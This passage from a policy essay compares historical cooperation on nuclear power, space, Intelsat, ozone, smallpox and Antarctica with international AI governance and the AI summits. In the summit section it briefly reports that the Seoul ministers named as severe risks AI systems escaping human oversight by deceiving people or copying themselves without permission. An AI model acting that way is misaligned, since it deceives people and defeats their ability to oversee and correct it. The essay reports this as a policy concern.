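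| What a country receives | Could it help the country build dangerous AI? | Could the supplier withdraw it? | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, data and training | Yes, directly | Hardly, once delivered | Research reactors and trained scientists |
| Remote access to an AI system | Somewhat, since its answers can help to train another system | Yes, at any time | Imported reactor fuel |
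| A share of the profits | Only by paying for other things | Future payments only | Cheap electricity from a neighbour's reactor |

Computing power can fall into either of the first two rows. A country that rents chips in a foreign data centre loses access when the owner cuts the connection, but it can keep using chips on its own soil. Copies of a finished model are even harder to recover, because a recipient can duplicate the files.

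The benefits that are safest to share appeal least to the countries receiving them. Dennis and co-authors discuss technological self-determination, the wish of poorer countries to shape and control the technology they use, as one motive for benefit sharing. A government that runs its hospitals on an American AI system would be as vulnerable to American pressure as Taiwan was in 1977, so it may well prefer its own chips. Iran's experience after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement gives such a government reason to worry even if it keeps every promise.

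Both kinds of proposal also work better with countries that lack advanced AI than with a rival that builds its own. China has little need for American models, so offering access to them would not persuade it to accept limits. China could also sell chips and AI services, without requiring any limits, to countries that the coalition turned away. The threat to cut off a country that breaks the rules would then be a much weaker deterrent, unless the United States and China first agreed to impose similar conditions on their customers.

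## Space: a treaty, joint missions and two rival Moon programmes

Rival governments have spoken more warmly of a common future in space than in any other field. In his *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations* on 20 September 1963 (JFK Library, 1963), President Kennedy asked why the first flight to the Moon should "be a matter of national competition" and invited the Soviet Union to go there with the United States. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that Kennedy also accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft.

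In one speech, Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint project and a limit on a shared danger. The joint project never began, but the limit became a United Nations resolution within four weeks and a treaty in 1967.

### What the superpowers gave up in orbit

Western governments proposed keeping weapons out of space in 1957, but the Soviet Union refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. That year the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it later demanded that the United States also give up its foreign missile bases. It dropped this condition after the test ban. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* describes the Cuban missile crisis as the catalyst for possible cooperation in space, so fear probably helped.

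But both sides also had military reasons to agree. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to repair, whereas a missile in a silo can be launched at any time and cross the world in about half an hour. An American nuclear test in space in July 1962 had damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, which showed that a nuclear explosion there could harm the side that caused it.

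Both sides also wanted to keep their spy satellites. Black, Khan and Young record that in 1956 President Eisenhower approved a role for satellites in checking arms control agreements. The Soviet Union objected to spying from space until 1963, by which time it had spy satellites of its own. American officials thought they could detect violations with their own tracking stations, so they did not insist on inspections.

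The preamble to the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, refers to "the great prospects opening up before mankind". Under Article I, the exploration and use of space is "the province of all mankind" and should benefit every country. The treaty's firm limits are narrower and bar countries from claiming territory in space, placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or building military bases on the Moon.

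The treaty's strictest rule, that countries use a place "exclusively for peaceful purposes", applies to the Moon and other celestial bodies, where nobody had any weapons, but not to orbit, where both superpowers had military satellites. The treaty also allows missiles to pass through space on their way to a target. The Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to send its warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit. American officials said this did not break the treaty because the warhead would come down before completing a circuit.

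The "province of all mankind" clause has had little visible effect, since it does not say what any country must share. The ban on territorial claims required more of countries, but in January 1967 neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each gave up territory that its rival might have claimed. A windfall clause for AI would rely on the same uncertainty, because companies are more likely to promise to share very large profits before they know which of them will earn them.

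The treaty had 118 parties by late 2025, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. But its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has come under strain. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this but vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. If the Americans are right, the ban held while orbital bombs had little military value and became less secure when Russia saw a use for them.

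### A promise to share the Moon's resources

In 1979 the General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, which would have given the hopeful language of the 1967 treaty some practical content. It declares the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Once mining becomes feasible, the agreement's parties are to set up an international system to manage it and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped explore the Moon.

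The United States and the Soviet Union took part in negotiating the Moon Agreement, but neither signed it. American campaigners for space settlement argued that nobody would invest in mining under its planned system for sharing the benefits. France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024 and left 17 parties, none of which had landed a spacecraft on the Moon. The countries most likely to mine the Moon had accepted a general statement about benefiting everyone, but rejected a system that might have set how much they had to share.

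### Why nobody took up the Moon offer

Kennedy had suggested a joint Moon mission before. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), he raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, less than two weeks after announcing the Apollo programme. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first.

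Kennedy's staff also saw such offers as useful publicity. In a February 1962 memorandum, quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*, the White House urged NASA to look for good joint projects because of the political advantages of appearing "forthcoming and energetic".

Secrecy gave Soviet officials a reason to refuse. In a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015), the historian John Logsdon said that Khrushchev was at first interested in cooperating, but his advisers talked him out of it because it would reveal that the Soviet Union had no means of landing on the Moon. Henry Wallace had identified the same problem with the Baruch Plan.

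*Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reports a different account from Khrushchev's son Sergei, who said his father changed his mind in early November 1963 and decided to accept Kennedy's offer. Sergei was recalling this more than 30 years later, and his account could not be tested because Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November.

American politicians might have stopped the project anyway. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes a backlash among Kennedy's supporters in Congress. Most observers took the offer as a sign that the United States either could not reach the Moon by 1970 or no longer wanted to pay for the attempt, according to a 1963 article quoted in Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending its budget on a joint landing. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had been the main justification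 for Apollo's enormous cost, and a partnership would have weakened that justification.

### Did joint missions improve relations?

The two countries flew together only after their relations had improved. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement for the Apollo-Soyuz mission in Moscow in May 1972, at the summit that produced the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. In July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and their commanders shook hands.

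The mission did not prevent later quarrels between the two countries. Further joint flights were planned but never took place, and in 1982 the United States let the underlying space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. However, a later version of the mission's docking mechanism connected the American space shuttle to Mir, the Russian space station, in 1995.

That second partnership also followed a political change, the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Between 1995 and 1998, shuttles docked with Mir nine times, and seven American astronauts lived aboard the station. NASA paid Russia about $400 million under the main contract. In 1993 the United States had also invited Russia to join the project that became the International Space Station.

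The United States cooperated partly because it feared what unemployed Russian rocket engineers might do. In 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport who were about to leave for North Korea. The United States also wanted Russia to restrict its missile exports. In July 1993, Russia agreed to sell India rocket engines without the technology to make them, and in September it promised to follow international rules on missile exports. The hopeful joint project was therefore also a bargain, in which Russia received money and a place on the station in return for limits on its sales.

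It is hard to tell how much proliferation this prevented. Russian organisations continued to help Iran's missile programme in the late 1990s, and Congress responded in 2000 by restricting NASA's payments to Russia for the station. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2005 because NASA would soon need seats on Russian spacecraft. This dependence on Russia had made the American threat to withhold money less credible.

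### A station neither side could run alone

The International Space Station has had people aboard continuously since November 2000, despite two severe crises between its main partners. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. The United States had retired its shuttles in 2011, so its astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister facing American sanctions, suggested they use a trampoline, but Russia kept selling NASA seats on Soyuz.

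Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of the partnership. The United States no longer needed Soyuz seats, because the American company SpaceX could now carry astronauts. But the two halves of the station still depended on each other. The Russian half provided most of the thrust that kept the station from losing altitude. The American half supplied much of the electricity, as well as the gyroscopes that normally kept the station pointing the right way. Either government could have wrecked the station by withdrawing abruptly, but would also have endangered its own crew.

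Other space projects with Russia stopped within weeks. Russia recalled its rocket crews from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana and stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. The European Space Agency suspended a joint mission due to send a rover to Mars that September. These projects had equally hopeful aims, and losing them was expensive, but stopping them put no crew in danger. This suggests that cooperation on the station survived more because the station's parts depended on each other than because of the ideals behind it.

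Russia's lack of alternatives probably helped too. In July 2022 the head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Russian officials soon said they wanted to stay until they had a station of their own. The same month, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that at least one American and one Russian would be aboard even if one country's spacecraft could not fly.

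NASA and Roscosmos still fly each other's crew members to the International Space Station. According to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026), they renewed the agreement in November 2026. NASA's spokesman gave a practical reason rather than appealing to friendship between nations, saying that the agreement ensures the presence of people trained for critical maintenance and spacewalks.

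The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of Roscosmos announced a two-year extension of the joint work, though air leaks on the ageing station had strained relations between the agencies. The agencies signed no documents, according to Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). The lack of a signed agreement matters less when each side can see every day whether the other is doing its share.

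The International Space Station is among the most durable joint projects that rivals have built, but it did not prevent the war in Ukraine or save New START. The arrangement would also be difficult to copy for AI, because the partners designed the station so that each supplied something the others needed, whereas a government that can train its own models does not need its rival in that way.

### Intelsat and an AI project modelled on it

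The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat offered its members a commercial benefit. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how members paid for the system and in exchange received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technical information.

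The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, and influence in developing countries that might otherwise become communist. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

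Votes depended on expected use, which made the United States by far the largest member. It accepted that its role would later shrink, in exchange for a quick agreement that gave it control at the start.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT, a private American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
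| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Allowed under a set procedure |

The United States did not have complete control even in the early years. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay these but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

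Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It had about 80 members by 1973 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat. The end of the Cold War removed much of America's reason for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

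Forethought thinks a similar organisation could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically useful mental work. A small group of allies would begin under a temporary agreement, with votes weighted to give the United States the most control. A later, more detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes and ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. The aim is a temporary monopoly that would have room to slow down, without letting one country control the result.

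Forethought argues that AGI could make allies easier to persuade, because even a small share of its benefits would be worth a great deal. This is Drexler's argument applied to friendly countries. But Forethought recognises that AGI would matter much more for military power than communications satellites did, which makes governments less willing to share it. The United States gave up some future control of Intelsat partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. If it expected its lead in AI to grow, it would have less reason to do the same.

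Intelsat is also a weaker precedent for cooperation between rivals than between allies. Its members shared a benefit, but much of the American enthusiasm for it came from competition with the Soviet Union, which was not a member. The Soviet Union lost some influence and business when Intersputnik failed, but a country left out of a project to build AGI might fear for its independence, and would have far more reason to race or to sabotage the project. Forethought accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but expects a small group of allies to be much more feasible.

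### Two programmes for the Moon

The United States works with Russia in space but does almost no joint work there with China. Since 2011 Congress has attached the Wolf Amendment to NASA's budget. It stops NASA from working directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies, unless Congress authorises the work or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no security risk. The amendment made a shared station or a joint Moon landing very unlikely, but it did not create the rivalry, since China had already approved its own crewed space programme in 1992.

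The two countries now lead separate plans to return people to the Moon. The American plan is Artemis. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, which NASA (2026) describes as a "practical set of principles" for cooperation in space exploration. Signatories promise to explore peacefully, be open about their plans, help astronauts in distress and publish scientific results. The accords are not legally binding. They treat mining as compatible with the ban on claiming territory, and they do not require anyone to share the proceeds, which the Moon Agreement might have required.

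Membership has grown quickly. Serbia became the 69th signatory in July 2026, and NASA welcomed Vietnam as the 78th on 28 October. Neither China nor Russia has signed.

China and Russia are planning the International Lunar Research Station, with facilities on the Moon, in orbit around it and on Earth. RIA Novosti's *Еще одна страна присоединилась к проекту российско-китайской лунной станции* (2026) lists 16 countries, including Russia and China, and two international organisations as members. Russia is responsible for building the station's nuclear power plant, which it aims to complete by 2036. Its only attempt to land on the Moon since 1976 ended in a crash in 2023, as Space Daily's *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China* (2026) notes. China may therefore depend less on Russia than the United States did when only Soyuz could take its astronauts to the International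 Space Station.

China's language is at least as hopeful as America's. People's Daily Online's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) quotes the Chinese space agency's commitment to "equality, mutual benefit, peaceful utilization and win-win cooperation". China has also offered other countries real benefits. In November 2026 a Pakistani, Muhammad Zeeshan Ali, became the first foreign astronaut to board its Tiangong space station, and two Chinese Moon missions are due to carry foreign instruments.

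The groups overlap a little, since Thailand, Senegal and Serbia have joined both. Smaller countries lose little by accepting benefits from both sides. In 2025 China also gave scientists at American institutions access to Moon samples it had collected in 2020. The leaders of the two programmes both say they want peaceful exploration that benefits everyone, but they have not combined their programmes.

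Both programmes are also interested in the same sites near the Moon's south pole, where some ridges get sunlight for most of the year and nearby craters contain ice that could supply water and fuel. Only a few sites offer both, so the first users would gain at the expense of later ones. The Artemis Accords propose "safety zones", in which countries would coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work. China has not accepted that arrangement, and the 1967 treaty, which China and the United States have both joined, does not specify how close a newcomer may land to another country's base.

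## Ozone, smallpox, Antarctica and the global development goals

The same two military rivals dominated both nuclear weapons and space, so the record of cooperation in those fields may not be typical. Governments have also tried to cooperate on the ozone layer, smallpox, Antarctica and global development. The ozone agreement grew mainly out of fear, while the smallpox campaign and the development goals grew mainly out of hope. The Antarctic Treaty grew out of both.

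### From spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how differently governments reacted. American shoppers cut purchases of spray cans by more than half, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. European governments thought the evidence was too speculative, and Britain was also protecting a large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. Talks on international limits were still deadlocked in 1984.

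In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The "hole" in the ozone layer, which grew to the size of the United States, gave the public something to picture. Fear helped to restart the talks, but officials in Washington also had to be convinced that controls were worth the money. The table shows the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates in 1985 dollars.

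| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | None | None | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
| Countries adopt the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The benefits came mostly from preventing skin cancers and cataracts over almost two centuries, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But officials believed controls would repay their cost many times over even if no other country joined. Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it had no reason to defect. It still needed a treaty, because by 2100 growing production elsewhere would have wiped out nearly all the benefit of acting alone.

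Industry changed sides too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had about a quarter of the world market. According to Dialogue Earth, the company had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. In 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. It probably expected to profit from selling substitutes, and a treaty would stop foreign competitors from undercutting them with CFCs.

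Participants later gave simpler explanations. Maxwell (1997) recounts that diplomats credited a new global environmental consciousness, while the companies said they had merely followed the science. Maxwell accepts that both mattered but thinks these accounts leave out the role of DuPont and other large producers.

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. The Americans had wanted a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans a freeze. The 50 per cent figure did not mark a known point at which the ozone layer would be safe, but an agreed limit of this kind could help when a danger has no known threshold. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out several CFCs completely.

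### Trade threats and payments

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have attracted the factories that members were closing. To prevent this, the protocol restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that this made joining resemble a coordination game, since a country is better off joining once enough others have. The threat to restrict trade was believable because members would otherwise lose business to non-members. When Russia later threatened to break the rules, members threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that this worked.

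Barrett warns that the method may not transfer to other problems. Cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because a country then also gains more by leaving the work to others. Deterring a country from doing so takes a harsher penalty, which the others may be unwilling to impose because it would hurt them too. This complicates Drexler's argument that a huge prize makes sharing easier.

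Poorer countries had used few CFCs but expected to need more. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90 per cent of the problem. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and richer members created a fund to help pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed on the fund. In Barrett's view, the payments extended the cuts to poor countries and made it fair to threaten trade restrictions against countries that had little to gain from the treaty, but did little to make rich countries cut their own emissions.

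Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by roughly a third since about 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. In their 2022 assessment, WMO and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

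Compliance has been good, though not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the discovery. Monitoring stations in other countries could detect the cheating without inspectors in Chinese factories. The protocol also has gaps. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that the ozone layer's recovery could be delayed by up to a decade, partly because of rising emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials.

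Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce these too, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of them peaked in 2023. Money may be harder to find this time. Expert advisers estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Rabe (2026) expects any withdrawal of American support to damage the system significantly but not fatally.

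### Smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958, at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Minneapolis, Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradicating the disease worldwide. The Soviet Union had just rejoined the WHO after leaving in 1949. The assembly adopted the goal the following year. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back, so the country had a practical interest in ending the disease elsewhere.

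The shared goal achieved little at first, because governments gave it hardly any money. The WHO was concentrating on malaria, whose eradication the United States strongly supported. President Lyndon Johnson put American money and staff behind smallpox eradication in 1965, starting with a programme in West and Central Africa. In 1966 the assembly narrowly approved a special budget of $2.4 million a year. Donald Henderson, an American, led the intensified campaign, and the Soviet Union gave most of the donated vaccine, about 1.4 billion doses by 1979. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

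Smallpox eradication is the best example in this history of enemies achieving a positive goal together. Neither superpower lost anything when the other was free of smallpox, and getting there first brought no advantage. Both could also stop vaccinating their own people once the disease was gone. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year protecting itself against smallpox, while the whole international campaign cost about $300 million over more than a decade. Progress was easy to check because smallpox causes a visible rash and health workers could search villages for cases.

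The success against smallpox depended heavily on the disease itself. Eradicating malaria was just as attractive a goal and received more money for years, but mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs. In 1969 the WHO gave up on eradicating malaria everywhere within a fixed time. Smallpox was a much easier target, since it infects only humans and a single vaccination usually protected people for years.

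The joint campaign also did not make the superpowers trust each other with the virus. While some Soviet laboratories were supplying vaccine to the world, others in the country were developing smallpox as a weapon, and they continued after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Eradication made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating. The United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus, and governments have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy them. Both countries wanted to end the disease, but each has been reluctant to give up a virus that the other might secretly keep.

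### Antarctica

The British scientists who reported the ozone loss in 1985 used measurements from Halley, an Antarctic station that dates from the International Geophysical Year. This worldwide research programme ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set up stations in Antarctica, shared their results and agreed that the work would not affect anyone's territorial claims.

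Seven of the twelve countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

In 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate an Antarctic treaty, which all twelve signed in December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Article IV neither recognises nor rejects existing territorial claims, and it forbids new ones. Inspectors from the main parties have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all stations. The Soviet Union accepted this in Antarctica, where it had little to hide, while it was still resisting inspections on its own territory.

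Scientific idealism is a more plausible cause of cooperation in Antarctica than in most of the space programme. In Antarctica the joint research came before the treaty, whereas Apollo-Soyuz followed an improvement in US-Soviet relations. Scientists had shown that rivals could work side by side, and their rule that research would not affect territorial claims gave diplomats a model for Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty.

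But governments had also been looking for a settlement before the scientists arrived. The United States proposed putting Antarctica under joint control in 1948 but failed to win over most of the claimants. By 1958 the Soviet Union had stations there and intended to keep them, which worried Australia and other countries nearby. The treaty let these countries keep Soviet weapons out without fighting over who owned what. Countries also gave up little by signing, because none had a major military base or a mine there.

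The Antarctic Treaty survived a war between two of its members, Argentina and Britain, which fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and both remained in the treaty. Cooperation has been harder where countries want to exploit resources. In 1988 the parties agreed on rules for mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the parties adopted a ban on mining instead. Fishing is already profitable, and China and Russia spent years blocking proposals for large new marine reserves.

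### Seventeen goals

In 2015 every member of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims with 169 targets, most of them to be met by 2030. They include ending poverty and hunger, improving health and protecting the environment. They are the closest thing to a positive vision that the whole world has endorsed. The goals are not legally binding, and governments report on their progress voluntarily.

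Biermann, Hickmann and Senit (2022) led a team of 61 researchers who reviewed more than 3,000 studies to find out what the global development goals had changed. They looked for changes in laws and policies, in institutions, and in how people talk about development, and found mostly changes in how people talk. By then 176 countries had presented reports on their progress, and some had set up offices or committees for the goals. But there was little evidence that governments had moved substantial amounts of money or passed more demanding laws because of the goals.

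Governments tended to pick the goals that matched what they were already doing. Paraguay's development plan for 2030, for example, dated from 2014, the year before the goals were adopted, and the government never merged the two. In one study, 70 per cent of chief executives saw the goals as a powerful way to speed up their companies' work on sustainability, but other researchers warned of "SDG washing", in which companies relabel ordinary business as work towards the goals.

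Many of the studies assumed that any change in line with the goals after 2015 happened because of them. That would tend to exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the lack of larger changes more convincing. But the review covered studies published up to April 2021, mostly in English, and had little information about the poorest countries. The goals may also work slowly. Biermann and colleagues found that campaigners in some countries were using them to hold governments to account.

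Every government endorsed the global development goals, but that did not guarantee lasting support. In March 2025 the United States told the UN General Assembly that it rejected the goals, and it faced no penalty.

### Comparing the four

| | Ozone | Smallpox | Antarctica | Development goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Slight, apart from profits on substitutes | A world without the disease | A continent for science | A better life for everyone |
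| Fear | Skin cancer and a growing hole | Death, and cases from abroad | Soviet or American bases, and fights over claims | Poverty and environmental damage, but no single disaster |
| Was the prize rivalrous? | Partly, because companies competed for the market | No | Not much in 1959, more so for fish and minerals | Partly, because the goals compete for money |
| Payments | A fund for poorer countries | Donated vaccine, money and staff | None | Aid, but no payment tied to the goals |
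| Enforcement | Trade restrictions | None, but health workers checked for cases | Inspections, but no set penalties | Voluntary reports |
| Result | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs | Eradication by 1980 | No military bases, and claims on hold | Mostly changes in language |

Fear was strong in the ozone case and hope was strong in the smallpox case. Both efforts succeeded, so neither motive seems necessary. The development goals had the broadest vision and the weakest results. In the three successes, governments had a specific task, could see whether others were doing it, and gave up little they valued. The nuclear and space agreements fit this pattern fairly well, since the superpowers readily gave up orbital weapons, which they did not much want.

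But four cases cannot establish a cause, especially when they are famous and three are successes. The development goals differ from smallpox eradication in cost, precision, number of aims and enforcement, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. Adding malaria would weaken the pattern, because that campaign also had a specific goal and no prize for countries to compete over, and it failed. The entries in the table are also matters of judgement. Someone who counted protecting the ozone layer as a hope could classify the Montreal Protocol as a success for positive visions.

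### What 224 studies say about treaties

A review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in 2022 avoided hand-picked cases by collecting every statistical study it could find of whether treaties among more than two countries had worked. As Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to an interview with Hoffman, Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

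Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. That average can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol, and many treaties have never had a good statistical test.

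Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or the threat of expulsion. This fits the ozone case and supports the view that interests and penalties matter more than stated reasons. But adding penalties to a treaty might not make it work, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. The review did not compare treaties motivated by a positive vision with those motivated by a threat.

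Oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. This may not count against verification, because a government that reports to a committee on its human rights record is in a very different position from one that lets foreign officers count its missiles. Information about cheating helps only if someone will act on it. Trade treaties have an advantage here because a country that breaks the rules can lose access to its partners' markets.

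Larger forums also tended to produce weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators dilute a text until everyone can accept it. This trade-off between breadth and depth counts against starting AI cooperation with a declaration that nearly every country can sign.

Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification, and those that started when the treaty became law found none. This offers some support to people who value common aims, since Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal. But governments may also sign after deciding to change, as many did with CFCs, which they began cutting before the Montreal Protocol took effect.

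## Governments and AI: summits, a new organisation and a US-China channel

Poirier and Hoffman's finding that larger forums tend to produce weaker treaties fits AI diplomacy quite well. Governments met in 2023 to discuss a danger, but their meetings are now mostly about benefits, and more governments sign the resulting texts, which promise less. Some governments may be more willing to take part when the focus is on benefits. Changes in the governments in power, the hosts and the guest lists over the same period could also explain the increase in signatories.

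### Five texts from four summits

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Seoul summit produced one text from leaders and another from ministers, both of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The table shows how many times "risk" and "safety" occur in the body of each text, including plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

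| Text | Endorsers | "Risk" | "Safety" | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | Study the risks together and write policies at home |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | Support AI safety institutes and link them |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | About 20 | About 20 | Identify the point at which risks become severe |
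| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | Widen access to AI and start a UN dialogue |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | 0 | 0 | Take note of voluntary charters, platforms and guides |

The Bletchley signatories were especially worried about AI's effects on cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that might not do what people intended. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to base their own policies on it, while "recognising our approaches may differ", but a government could do both without changing its plans.

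The ministers in Seoul came closer to setting a limit. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds beyond which an AI system would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were systems that might help terrorists or other groups make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

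The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no such thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but put access to AI first in their list of priorities. Some of them launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration. The signatories took note of several initiatives, including a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI and a guide to training workers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes much of the language as aspirational and drawn from past UN resolutions. AI companies also made weaker pledges in New Delhi than they had in Seoul.

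More countries therefore signed at later summits and the commitments became weaker, though neither trend was steady. The Seoul ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley declaration and had almost as many signatories, but China signed neither Seoul text. The commitments also had little room to weaken, because no government had accepted a binding limit.

The two earlier summits led to some continuing cooperation. Governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who presented the latest edition in New Delhi. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute after Bletchley and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the center still convenes an international network of similar institutes. This cooperation has produced research and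 testing methods and has so far survived a change of American government, but it does not slow anyone's development of AI.

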